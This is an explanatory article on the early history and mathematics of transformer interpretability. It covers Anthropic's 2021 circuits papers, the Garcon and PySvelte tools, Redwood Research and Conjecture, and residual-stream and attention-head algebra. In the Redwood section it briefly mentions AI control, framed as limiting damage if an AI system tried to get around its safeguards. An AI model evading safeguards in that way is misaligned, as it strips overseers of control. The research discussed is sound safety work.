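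The researchers also kept using interactive figures, as they had in the vision articles. They argued that without visualisation, researchers have to rely on summary statistics, which are too crude for something as complicated as a neural network. They released PySvelte, a software library for making such figures. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website they set up for their papers, was still publishing visualisation tools in May 2026, when it introduced HeadVis for examining attention heads.

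The group needed its own website because the journal that ran the vision thread had stopped publishing. On 2 July 2021 Distill (2021) announced a one-year break, which later became indefinite. Its volunteer editors were burnt out. They had spent more than 50 hours each on some early articles, and found it hard to mentor authors whose work they might then have to reject. Some critics thought the journal looked corrupt because it published its editors' own articles. The editors also no longer believed that a journal persuaded institutions to take unusual formats seriously, and they recommended that most authors publish their work themselves.

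Distill's break probably did not cause the move to language models. The journal allowed existing threads to continue, and in the podcast Olah still said he mostly published there. The break did change how the work was reviewed. Three anonymous reviewers had assessed the CLIP article, but for the transformer papers the group asked colleagues for feedback and sometimes added comments and replications from other researchers. Distill's editors thought such informal review was often faster and more constructive, but it also lets authors choose who reviews their work.

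### The case against the move

The vision project was unfinished. Its researchers understood fewer than a third of InceptionV1's neurons well, and OpenAI wrote that the CLIP study had "only scratch[ed] the surface". Olah said that nobody knew why polysemantic neurons form, or whether they would disappear in larger models. He carried this problem over to language models, where his best tool for studying neurons no longer worked. He told 80,000 Hours that a careful researcher could find something new in almost any neural network, but that progress on language models might have more impact.

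Meanwhile, language-processing researchers had been studying transformers for years, and had done so much work on BERT that people called it "BERTology". Much of this work used probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors to test whether they contain, for example, a word's part of speech. Olah called himself "an amateur in that space" and praised some of the work, including a visualisation by Google researchers in which the vectors for "die" formed separate clusters for the German article and the English verb. He objected that many of these studies began with a linguistic category and looked for it, which could miss categories the researchers hadn't thought of, as a search of CLIP might have missed geography. A successful probe also shows only that a vector contains information, not that the model uses it.

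That criticism doesn't apply to all of the earlier research. Geva and colleagues, for example, chose which MLP neurons to study without linguistic categories in mind.

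## The interpretability teams formed at laboratories and startups, 2021 to 2022

Only a few people were reverse-engineering language models in 2021. In a 2025 podcast episode, 80,000 Hours estimated that the field had grown in about five years from a handful of people to potentially hundreds. Most of the early researchers worked at AI companies or at organisations less than two years old, and several moved between them.

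### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice-president of safety and policy, left to found Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Chris Olah, another founder, had started at Google Brain as an intern in 2015 and moved to OpenAI in 2018 to lead its interpretability team.

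In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It named interpretability as one of its aims and said it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research". In April 2022 Anthropic, which then had about 40 people, raised another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November.

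Olah, Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson and Neel Nanda did most of the research for the two transformer papers. The first paper has 25 authors and the second has 26, partly because most of Anthropic's technical staff helped build the system that trained the models.

For the first paper, Olah developed the basic ideas, discovered induction heads and wrote the draft. Elhage trained the attention-only models and found neurons that seemed to delete old information from the residual stream. Olsson worked out what dozens of individual neurons and heads did. Nanda improved the group's understanding of how heads combine and analysed the small models with Olah. Elhage and colleagues describe these contributions as examples only, because the four developed the framework together over a year of conversations and experiments.

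Olsson did most of the research for the second paper, with Olah as her mentor. Olah had noticed a bump in the training loss of a two-layer model and connected it with in-context learning. Elhage trained models with a modified attention mechanism to test that connection, and Olah, Nanda and Olsson wrote the programs that score each head's behaviour.

Nanda had left Anthropic by February 2023, when he discussed his independent research and the teaching material he was writing for newcomers on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023). He joined DeepMind later that year, while Olah stayed at Anthropic.

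### Training models in order to study them

A team inside a laboratory could have models trained to suit its research questions. Olsson and colleagues used twelve small models with one to six layers, half of them without MLP layers. All twelve were trained on the same text in the same order, so differences in the text could not explain differences between the models. The group also trained a second set on books alone to check whether the choice of text mattered.

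The researchers saved a snapshot of all the weights in each small model every 50 training steps. This gave them 200 snapshots per model, about 50 million tokens apart, so they could see when each head acquired its behaviour.

The six larger models had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters and came from a series that Anthropic also used in other research. The group had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each, saved every time the number of training steps doubled. Induction heads form over about 2.5 billion tokens of training, and the group had about 50 snapshots of each small model from that period but only one or two of each large one. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the curves for the large models harder to judge.

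The company's cluster also had spare computing time, which the group could often use for its ablations. The 50,000 ablations required more computation than any of the group's other measurements, but they could be split into small jobs for single GPUs. The group did not run ablations on the six larger models.

Outsiders could do some of this. In August 2021, Stanford's Mistral project released ten models in GPT-2's two smallest sizes, with around 600 snapshots of each. EleutherAI, a collective of mostly volunteer researchers formed in 2020, trained larger models and published the weights. It released GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, in March 2021. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in February 2022 and was bigger than any model in Anthropic's study.

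Outsiders did not have a series of models, from tiny to large, trained in the same way and with snapshots of each. EleutherAI released something close to that in 2023, a year after Anthropic's induction-head results. Its Pythia set had 16 models of up to 12 billion parameters, with 154 snapshots of each.

University researchers depended on these public models. Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, looked for induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo on computers that EleutherAI provided, and later joined DeepMind's interpretability team. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues, at MIT and other universities, used a GPT-2 model in early 2022 to study where transformers store facts.

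### Garcon and PySvelte

A researcher can load a small model into a notebook, a document that runs code one piece at a time, and read its activations directly. This no longer works when a model is so large that it has to be divided among several computers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Garcon*, described Anthropic's solution, which is to run the model on a server that researchers control from their notebooks:

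1. The researcher gives the location of a saved model. Garcon detects how many GPUs it needs and starts one process on each.
2. The researcher chooses a "probe point", such as the neurons in a particular MLP layer, and attaches a short function written in Python.
3. Garcon runs a text through the model. At the probe point, the function receives the activations and can save them or replace them with different ones, which the rest of the model then uses.

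An ablation takes only a few lines of code, because the function only sets an activation to zero. The functions run on the server, which matters because a large model produces so much data. Anthropic's 13-billion-parameter model had 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers. With the usual four neurons per number in each layer, it would have 819,200 neurons. Saving all their activations for one text of 8,192 tokens, at two bytes each, would take about 13 gigabytes.

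Researchers sometimes ran millions of texts through a model to find those that activated each neuron most. With Garcon, a function could keep a running list of the top ten texts for each neuron and discard the rest. Elhage and colleagues estimated that sending every activation back to the researcher instead would make such a search orders of magnitude slower.

Garcon had only about 1,000 lines of code, but it relied so heavily on Anthropic's other software that the group published a description rather than a tool others could run. The group used Garcon for nearly all its interpretability work. It saved time even with small models, because a server could keep a popular model loaded. Elhage and Olsson built an internal website on top of it, where colleagues could edit a text and see how the activations and attention patterns changed. Other Anthropic teams also began using Garcon to explore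 models.

Nanda later wrote TransformerLens, which gave outsiders similar access to models small enough to run on their own machines. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) introduced the closest public counterpart for larger models. NDIF runs large open models on shared servers, and researchers use NNsight to send experiments to them. Neither tool gives access to the internals of a model whose weights are private.

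Researchers train models in Python, but the best tools for interactive graphics use web languages. With Anthropic's *PySvelte*, someone who knew web programming could write a visualisation once, and colleagues who did not could call it from Python like any other function. They could also publish the result as a web page with one command. Researchers used it to explore the attention patterns of individual heads on real text.

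Anthropic released the code as an unsupported example and archived it on 23 December 2021, the day after the first paper came out. Outsiders still used it. For example, the interpretability library *Unseal* draws its figures with a modified copy. Anthropic has released later tools on similar terms, including *headvis*, its 2026 viewer for attention heads, whose code is unmaintained.

### Redwood Research and Conjecture

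Redwood Research is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that began work in 2021. In October of that year it had ten staff, led by Nate Thomas, Buck Shlegeris and Bill Zito. It estimated that about 100 people worldwide were doing alignment research motivated by existential risk, around 30 of them at industry laboratories. By July 2022 it had received over $9.4 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy and nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum.

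In its first project, Redwood tried to train a language model never to continue a story with someone getting injured, but failed to make it reliable enough. It then moved much of its staff, which peaked at about 15 researchers, to interpretability. They replicated Anthropic's findings on two-layer models, traced a larger circuit in GPT-2, and developed causal scrubbing, a way to score how well an explanation accounts for what a model does.

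Those scores helped to end the programme. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, published in January 2026, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt recalled that explanations they had believed in scored badly. Greenblatt had also tried to find out how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He picked this choice because it accounts for a relatively large part of a model's loss, not because it looked easy. He found a great many small heuristics and no simple way to write them down.

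Greenblatt thinks other researchers often choose behaviour that is easy to explain and find one mechanism behind it, without checking how much of the effect that mechanism produces. By the end of 2022 both men doubted that mechanistic interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort, and Shlegeris now says "what we should have done is not do interpretability". He still thinks such research can be worth doing for other reasons. One of Redwood's main interests is now AI control, which means limiting the damage an AI system could do even if it tried to get around its safeguards.

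Conjecture was a for-profit startup in London. Connor Leahy and Sid Black, two of EleutherAI's founders, announced it with Gabriel Alfour in April 2022. Black and colleagues soon reported in print that typical neurons in language models are polysemantic, a finding that relieved the Anthropic group.

In December 2022 Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture reported early experiments using sparse autoencoders to separate overlapping features. Anthropic and other laboratories later used this method on much larger models. Conjecture soon turned to building AI systems that reason in steps people can follow. Sharkey left in 2023 to help found Apollo Research, another safety organisation.

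### DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind's best-known interpretability study of the period, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), tested whether a network that had learned chess only by playing against itself had acquired concepts that human players use. Thomas McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for these concepts in the network's activations at different layers and stages of training, and found many of them. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, assessed how AlphaZero's opening play developed.

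Like Anthropic's work on induction heads, this study relied on training snapshots the company had kept. But McGrath and colleagues mostly started from human concepts and looked for them in the network, the approach Olah had criticised in language research. Their probes showed when each concept appeared, but not how AlphaZero computed or used it.

DeepMind's team did more work on transformers after Nanda arrived in 2023. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team had since stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now judged methods by whether they helped with specific, measurable safety tasks.

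The researchers who stayed at OpenAI finished the vision and CLIP projects in early 2021, but the company published little about the insides of language models over the next two years. In May 2023, it used GPT-4 to describe every MLP neuron in the largest GPT-2 model. Its researchers later trained weight-sparse transformers whose residual streams are easier to interpret. One of these researchers, Leo Gao, had founded EleutherAI with Leahy and Black.

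### The argument over working inside an AI company

Safety research at an AI company can also help the company raise money and improve its products. When Anthropic announced $580 million in funding, it listed interpretability first among its achievements and said that it had "begun to understand the source of pattern-matching behavior in large language models". Olsson and colleagues had published the evidence for this seven weeks earlier, and had acknowledged that for large models it was mainly correlational.

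Dario Amodei had worked on both papers. He contributed heavily to the framing of the first and suggested organising the second as a series of arguments. He was also responsible for raising money, so his fundraising role overlapped with his role in deciding how to present the findings. He had a long record as a researcher, so his involvement is not evidence that the results were distorted.

The worry about reputation mostly concerns what employees feel able to say. Shlegeris and Greenblatt think Anthropic's staff care more about safety than staff elsewhere, and that this puts the company under more pressure to look safe. They say some employees have doubts about its interpretability research but keep quiet to avoid undercutting colleagues. Greenblatt fears that the company will plan around interpretability solving problems that it probably won't solve. Their evidence is private conversations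 with people they do not name. They were describing the Anthropic of the mid-2020s more than the small team of 2021.

Supporters of working inside companies, including Olah in 2021, reply that safety researchers need early access to the newest models and to the people who train them. Anthropic adds that some safety problems appear only at large scale. Redwood Research accepted part of this argument in October 2021, calling industry laboratories "a reasonable bet" with less risk of producing nothing. But it also saw less chance of a great success there, because researchers would find it harder to stay focused on the central problems. Redwood's own plan depended on those laboratories adopting its techniques.

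Redwood, though outside the companies, also had conflicts of interest. Most of its money came from Open Philanthropy, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped run that foundation, sat on Redwood's three-person board.

Outside replication partly addresses both kinds of conflict. Olsson and colleagues invited comments from Lieberum and from Adam Scherlis of Redwood, who had found induction heads in public models and in Redwood's own small ones. Neither could repeat the measurements on Anthropic's larger models, where the claims were most uncertain. In May 2025 Anthropic released tools for tracing circuits and invited outsiders to look for new circuits. The tools work on open models, so outsiders can test the company's methods but cannot use them on the models it sells.

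## December 2021: the residual stream and the two halves of an attention head

Programmers usually make a transformer's code run fast by combining many small calculations into a few large matrix multiplications. Elhage and colleagues rewrote the same calculations in a form that gives the same outputs and is easier to interpret, though it would run more slowly. In this form, the running vector at each position is a channel through which all the layers communicate. Each attention head has two parts, one that determines which positions it attends to and one that determines what it adds to the vector as a result.

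### The residual stream as a channel

As in a ResNet, the running vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added. Here the starting vector is the token's embedding. Many researchers called the running vector the "embedding" at every layer. Elhage and colleagues preferred "residual stream" because the vector often comes to hold information about other tokens. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, a head may add information about "sat" to the vector at the second "cat".

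The stream does no computation of its own. Each layer has a matrix $W_I$ for reading from it and a matrix $W_O$ for writing to it, although an attention head has three reading matrices, for its queries, keys and values. Since the stream is a sum, what layer $m$ reads is also a sum, with one term for the embedding and one for each earlier layer:

$$W_I^{m} x = W_I^{m} x^{0} + \sum_{l<m} W_I^{m} W_O^{l}\, a^{l}$$

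where $x^0$ is the embedding and $a^l$ is the result that layer $l$ computed before writing it. The product $W_I^m W_O^l$ connects the two layers as if weights ran directly between them, however many layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights.

Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and a neuron in layer 2 writes its activation times $(1, 1)$. If a neuron in layer 7 reads with the weights $(1, -1)$, the virtual weight between them is $1 - 1 = 0$, and the earlier neuron has no direct effect on the later one. If the later neuron reads with $(1, 1)$, the virtual weight is 2. In a model with 3,072 neurons per MLP layer, the virtual weights between two MLP layers form a matrix of 9.4 million entries. These weights describe only the direct connection, and the layers in between may also process the first layer's output and pass on the result.

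### Subspaces and bandwidth

A layer can send information to some later layers and not others by writing in directions that only some of them read. If one head writes only to the first 64 coordinates of the stream and a later head reads only from the next 64, the two don't interact directly. The directions available to a head form a subspace, which need not line up with the coordinates. Heads typically work with 64 or 128 dimensions, so they can easily use separate subspaces in a wide stream. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents methods for identifying low-dimensional features that heads write to tokens and read from them.

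Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so Elhage and colleagues compared the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth. They found that in wide models, the token embeddings and the unembedding matrix each vary mostly within a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the stream free for other uses.

Even so, the stream should be crowded, because each MLP layer usually has four neurons for every dimension of the stream. In a 50-layer transformer, the neurons before layer 25 outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, as do the neurons after it. With a width of 768, signals from 76,800 neurons reach another 76,800 through 768 numbers. Elhage and colleagues supposed that the signals must overlap, in superposition, and expected the stream to be unusually hard to interpret. This was a major reason they studied the virtual weights instead of the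 stream itself.

Some newer models no longer use a plain sum. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that such a sum mixes the outputs of all earlier layers, so a layer cannot selectively reread the output of one much earlier layer. It uses a design from the Kimi team, also described in *Depth Memory* (2026), that makes each layer's input a weighted average of the embedding and the separate outputs of earlier layers. A softmax sets the weights, which differ from token to token. Researchers could still calculate virtual weights for such a model, but they would have to multiply each one by a factor that depends on the text.

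### Heads and neurons that delete information

If space in the stream is scarce, clearing out information that is no longer needed might help a model. Nelson Elhage found signs that some neurons do this. Their reading and writing weights point in nearly opposite directions, so when the stream contains a vector $v$ that activates such a neuron, the neuron adds something close to a negative multiple of $v$.

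Some attention heads could also delete information from the residual stream. They attend mainly to the present token, and their combined value and output matrix has large negative eigenvalues, so it reverses certain vectors. If the matrix turns $v$ into $-v$ and the head attends only to the present token, adding the head's output to the stream removes $v$. Elhage and colleagues called this "memory management" but described their evidence as only hints. They also noted that a head or neuron might delete information in some contexts and not in others.

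*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) tests this more directly in a four-layer model. Six of the eight heads in the third layer consistently wrote in the opposite direction to one head in the first layer, and together they removed 90.7% of its output. In a second run, the researchers stopped the six heads from reading that output through their value matrices. After the third attention layer, 91% of the first-layer head's output was left in the stream, compared with 12% in the normal run, so most of the deletion was a response to what that head had written.

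Direct logit attribution is the common method of splitting each logit into contributions from the parts of a model. When later heads mostly cancel an earlier head's effect, the method still assigns the earlier head its full effect and the later heads an opposite one. Both numbers are correct terms in the sum, but neither describes what the heads do.

Newer models often use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the stream. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) identifies "depletion" neurons, which weaken the direction they read, and "conditional depletion" neurons, whose effect depends on a separate signal in the stream. The second type fits the suggestion that some deletion happens only in certain contexts.

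### Whether the stream's coordinates mean anything

According to the rotation argument, the residual stream should have no preferred axes, which Elhage and colleagues call having no privileged basis. If so, a feature should be spread over all the coordinates. In a stream of 1,280 numbers, each coordinate would typically hold about $1/\sqrt{1280}$, or 2.8%, of the feature's magnitude.

Tim Dettmers, however, reported that certain coordinates in large transformers held values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated this in a 200-million-parameter model. A typical layer had extreme values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates. Kurtosis, a measure of how often a set of numbers contains extremes, should be 3 if the coordinates are arbitrary, but it was far higher. It fell to almost exactly 3 when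 the researchers applied a random rotation to the same vectors.

The architecture was not the cause. The three researchers replaced layer normalisation with a version that treats all directions alike and rotated the whole trained model, and its loss of about 3.02 nats barely changed. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the stream, and these performed as well as the original. In one of these models, the extreme values disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates the layers used for their calculations.

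They suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the size of each weight's update separately and so depends on the choice of coordinates. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this. A 12-million-parameter model reproduced the extreme coordinates when trained with Adam, but not with stochastic gradient descent, which does not adjust updates separately for each weight. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) isolates the same effect in a matrix-fitting problem. Rotating the coordinates changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, while gradient descent gave the same solution to within rounding error.

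The mathematical argument therefore holds for what a transformer can compute, but it doesn't cover which of the equivalent versions training produces. Extreme coordinates in a real model may be worth investigating, but a large value alone is weak evidence that a coordinate represents a concept.

### Splitting a head in two

In the original description of the transformer, the heads in a layer don't look independent. Each head produces a result vector $r^h$, the model stacks these vectors into one long vector, and a single matrix $W_O$ multiplies the stack. But Elhage and colleagues could cut that matrix into blocks, one for each head:

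$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^{1} & W_O^{2} & \cdots \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ r^{2} \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^{1} r^{1} + W_O^{2} r^{2} + \cdots$$

Stacking the heads is therefore the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding the products. Programmers stack them because one large multiplication runs faster. The sum is more useful for interpretation because it shows that heads in the same layer work independently. Textbooks such as *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) now also write the layer as a sum over heads.

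With each value vector written as $W_V x_j$, a head's output at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The attention weight $A_{ij}$ is an ordinary number, so it makes no difference whether the head mixes the positions before or after it multiplies by the matrices. To write this for all positions at once, Elhage and colleagues used the tensor product, $\otimes$. In $A \otimes W$, the matrix $A$ mixes positions and $W$ acts on the vector at each position separately. $\text{Id}$ is the identity matrix, which leaves its side unchanged. The head computes the values, mixes them and applies the output matrix, which gives, from right to left,

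$$h(x) = (\text{Id} \otimes W_O)(A \otimes \text{Id})(\text{Id} \otimes W_V)\, x$$

Tensor products obey the rule $(A \otimes B)(C \otimes D) = AC \otimes BD$, so the left-hand factors multiply to $A$ and the right-hand factors to $W_O W_V$:

$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\, x$$

The attention pattern simplifies in a similar way. The score between two positions is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, so if $x$ is a matrix with one column per token,

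$$A = \text{softmax}(x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x)$$

The softmax applies to each row. This version omits the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which the weights can absorb.

A head's four matrices thus appear only in two products. The first, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, belongs to the QK circuit, which determines how much each position attends to each earlier one. The second, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, belongs to the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes if it attends to a position. A query, key or value vector has little meaning alone. For example, rotating a head's value vectors and undoing the rotation in $W_O$ does not change the head's behavior.

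### A worked example

Take two tokens with the vectors $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0, 1)$. Let $W_{QK}$ have a single non-zero entry, 1.10, in its second row and first column. Token 2 then gives token 1 a score of 1.10 and itself a score of 0. Since $\exp(1.10)$ is about 3, softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Token 1 can attend only to itself.

Let the OV matrix swap the two coordinates of a vector:

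1. The head mixes the vectors for token 2: $0.75 \cdot (1, 0) + 0.25 \cdot (0, 1) = (0.75, 0.25)$.
2. The OV matrix swaps the coordinates, giving $(0.25, 0.75)$.
3. The head adds this to the stream at token 2, which becomes $(0, 1) + (0.25, 0.75) = (0.25, 1.75)$.

The tensor product does both jobs in one matrix. It contains a copy of the swap matrix for each pair of positions, multiplied by the attention weight for that pair, and acts on the two token vectors joined end to end:

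$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.75 & 0 & 0.25 \\ 0.75 & 0 & 0.25 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \\ 0.25 \\ 0.75 \end{bmatrix}$$

The last two numbers are the head's output at token 2. If the OV matrix left vectors unchanged instead of swapping their coordinates, token 2 would attend to the same positions, but the head would add $(0.75, 0.25)$.

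Most of the models in the 2021 paper had 12 heads of 64 dimensions, and so a residual stream of 768. In these models, $W_{OV}$ has $768 \times 768 = 589{,}824$ entries, but its rank, the number of independent directions in which it can write, is at most 64, because everything passes through a value vector of 64 numbers. The same limit applies to $W_{QK}$. $W_V$ and $W_O$ together have only 98,304 entries, so multiplying by each in turn takes a sixth of the computation. Elhage and colleagues warned that running a model with the combined matrices would be "horribly inefficient", and recommended keeping the matrices in factored form even for analysis.

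### Freezing the attention patterns

Apart from softmax, every step in a head is linear. Elhage and colleagues therefore imagined running an attention-only model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns held fixed, whatever the input. Without layer normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so researchers can split them exactly into separate contributions. This is the basis of path expansion, which writes the model as a sum of routes from input to output.

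A model with frozen attention weights is exact for the original input but only approximate for a different one, because the real weights change with the input. In the worked example, suppose $x_1$ doubles to $(2, 0)$. With frozen weights, the head adds $(0.25, 1.5)$ at token 2. In the real model, the score also doubles, to 2.20, which raises the attention on token 1 to 0.9, and the head adds $(0.1, 1.8)$.

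Anthropic's researchers later froze attention patterns to build attribution graphs, which show how a model's features influence one another on a given prompt. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues reported in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) that this made the graphs useless for many prompts. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had attended to the "B" in the prompt, but not why it had attended to "B" rather than "A" or "C".

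To find out, the team returned to the QK circuit. If the vectors at two positions are sums of features, $x_i = \sum_a f_a$ and $x_j = \sum_b g_b$, the attention score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{a,b} f_a^\top W_{QK}\, g_b$$

In practice the sum also includes terms for whatever the features fail to capture. For the history question, the largest terms included a "correct answer" feature at the right option. To test this explanation, the team weakened the feature there and strengthened it at the wrong options, and the model's answer changed. The method explains scores more fully than it explains attention patterns, because a position's final weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. The team still had to look for important competing scores by hand.

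### Biases, positions and layer normalisation

The equations leave out biases, the constants that many layers add to their results. This is harmless because a model can store a 1 in an extra coordinate of the stream, and a layer can then add the constant $b$ by multiplying that coordinate by $b$.

The 2021 models added positional information only when computing queries and keys, which kept it out of the residual stream. Many current models use rotary embeddings, which change the effective QK matrix according to the tokens' positions. In those models, as Kamath and colleagues note, attention scores depend on positional information that is not in the stream, so a single $W_{QK}$ does not fully explain where a head attends.

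Layer normalisation raises a larger problem. The models in the 2021 paper normalised the vector every time a layer read from the stream, but the equations ignore this. Elhage and colleagues justified the omission in an appendix. Subtracting the vector's average and applying the learned scales and constants are fixed operations that neighbouring weights can absorb. Only the division by the vector's standard deviation varies from input to input. For a given input, it multiplies everything a layer reads by the same number, so the contributions keep their relative sizes. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that the division makes contributions through different layers hard to compare.

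The argument fails when researchers ask what would happen without a head. Suppose the final vector is $(3, 4)$ and one head contributed $(0, 4)$. Dividing by the vector's length, 5, gives 0.6 for the first coordinate. Without the head, the vector is $(3, 0)$, its length is 3, and the first coordinate becomes 1, even though the head added nothing to that coordinate.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the size of this error. In GPT-2 Small, they calculated each head's direct effect on the correct logit with the normalisation held fixed, then compared it with the effect of actually subtracting the head's output at the end. On average, the two differed by 49% of the true effect.

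The team also removed layer normalisation from all four sizes of GPT-2, replacing one normalisation step at a time with a fixed scaling and training the model a little more after each replacement. This raised the loss by between 0.03 and 0.1 nats on filtered test text, and the error in the direct effects fell to zero. The largest model failed badly on a few unusual texts outside the filtered set. These results support Elhage and colleagues' view that normalisation isn't essential to how such models work. But the 49% error shows that treating it as fixed in an ordinary model can give misleading numbers for individual heads.

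### MLP layers and the limits of linearity

The framework can describe an MLP neuron's inputs and outputs. In a model with one attention layer and one MLP layer, multiplying the neuron's reading weights by the token embeddings shows which tokens activate it directly. Inserting a head's OV matrix between them shows which tokens activate it when that head attends to them. Multiplying the neuron's writing weights by the unembedding matrix shows which next tokens it makes more likely.

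A neuron's activation function is nonlinear, so the algebra cannot continue through it as it does through a head with a frozen pattern. Researchers have to work out what each neuron represents, and Elhage and colleagues mostly could not do this. The main exception was a group of neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

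*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on a Columbia University website, raises a broader objection to Elhage and colleagues' description of the stream's structure as "deeply linear", asking what it is linear with respect to. If a researcher adds a vector to the stream halfway through a model, the final vector does not simply change by that amount. Every later layer receives a different input and, because of the MLP layers and normalisation, may change its output in a complicated way. Even without a residual stream, a network's output is trivially a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the last layer and 0 on the rest. The note concludes that researchers should judge methods such as the logit lens by their results, not by appeal to the architecture.

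This is a sound objection to many uses of "linear" for full transformers, but it applies less to the 2021 analysis, which covers attention-only models and separates out the attention patterns. The note also argues that saying a layer reads only certain directions means little, because an MLP layer can read them all. But a head with 64 dimensions can't read every direction in a 768-dimensional stream, so knowing which ones it reads rules out many possible connections.

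### Whether heads are the right units

Treating each head as a unit assumes that each one corresponds to a single task in the model. Anthropic's later research gives reasons to doubt this, since one head may do several unrelated things and several heads may share one task.

Using its HeadVis viewer, Anthropic found a head with three separate behaviours in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The head attends from one line break to an earlier one, which helps measure the width of lines, a role researchers had already studied. It also links the parts of long words that the tokenizer has split, and the parts of years. For example, the tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It does this strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, for reasons the team did not explain.

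The evidence for shared tasks is less direct. In *Further investigation of attention superposition*, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly studied small artificial models that had to represent several attention behaviours with fewer heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues turned to real language models and trained a replacement for an attention layer, using 100,000 learned features. Each feature could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When the team restricted each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. This moderately increased their confidence that behaviours are spread across heads, but they described the whole report as preliminary. In May 2026 Anthropic still had no confirmed example of a specific behaviour spread across heads this way in a real language model.

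*Progress on Attention* also suggests that training coordinates the two halves of a head, even though the equations allow any QK circuit to be paired with any OV circuit. Features worked better when the team jointly learned what information moves and where it moves.

This makes a description of one head less informative about the whole model, but the equations still hold because a layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, whatever the heads do. Anthropic now regards heads as stand-ins for units it has yet to find. It expects those units to look roughly like attention heads, perhaps with a different number of dimensions.

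## One-layer attention-only models and the case for starting small

Elhage and colleagues first applied these equations to transformers with no MLP layers and at most two attention layers, hoping to recognise the same patterns in large models.

### The bet on attention

The group left out MLP layers partly because it had made little headway with them. It had made faster progress with attention heads, which also needed new methods. Without MLP layers, researchers can write out exactly how the heads in a small model affect its predictions.

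Before publishing, the group already had some evidence that work on small models could apply to larger ones. It had seen heads in large models that resembled those in its small ones, and had found circuits in ordinary transformers that involved only heads and embeddings. Even in a full transformer, the residual stream lets heads interact directly with the embeddings and with each other.

One objection to starting with attention-only models is that they leave out the MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected to understand less than a third of a large model this way. Training without MLP layers may also change what the heads learn, because the heads have to do work that neurons would otherwise do. Some findings could therefore be peculiar to small attention-only models.

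*Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (2023) proves that an MLP layer with $\ell$ neurons equals a sum of $\ell$ attention heads with one dimension each. The proof needs an extra "bias token" and an unusual rule about which positions each head may attend to. Converting every MLP layer this way makes the whole transformer attention-only, so methods for attention heads apply to all of it. But a layer of 3,072 neurons becomes 3,072 heads, and researchers still have to work out what each one does. Each neuron's non-linear step also ends up inside an attention pattern, which is the hardest part of a head to analyse. Understanding the rest of the transformer therefore still depended on later work on MLP neurons.

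### A model with no layers

The simplest model in the 2021 paper has no layers at all. It looks up the embedding of the present token and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get logits for the next one:

$$T = W_U W_E$$

With no attention layer to move information between positions, the model predicts the next token from the present token alone. The best it can do is learn bigram statistics, or how often each token follows another. Suppose "sat" follows "cat" 50% of the time, "slept" 30% and "ran" 20%. Softmax returns these probabilities if the logits are their natural logarithms, −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. Training therefore pushes $W_U W_E$ towards a table of log-probabilities. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, the model can only approximate that table.

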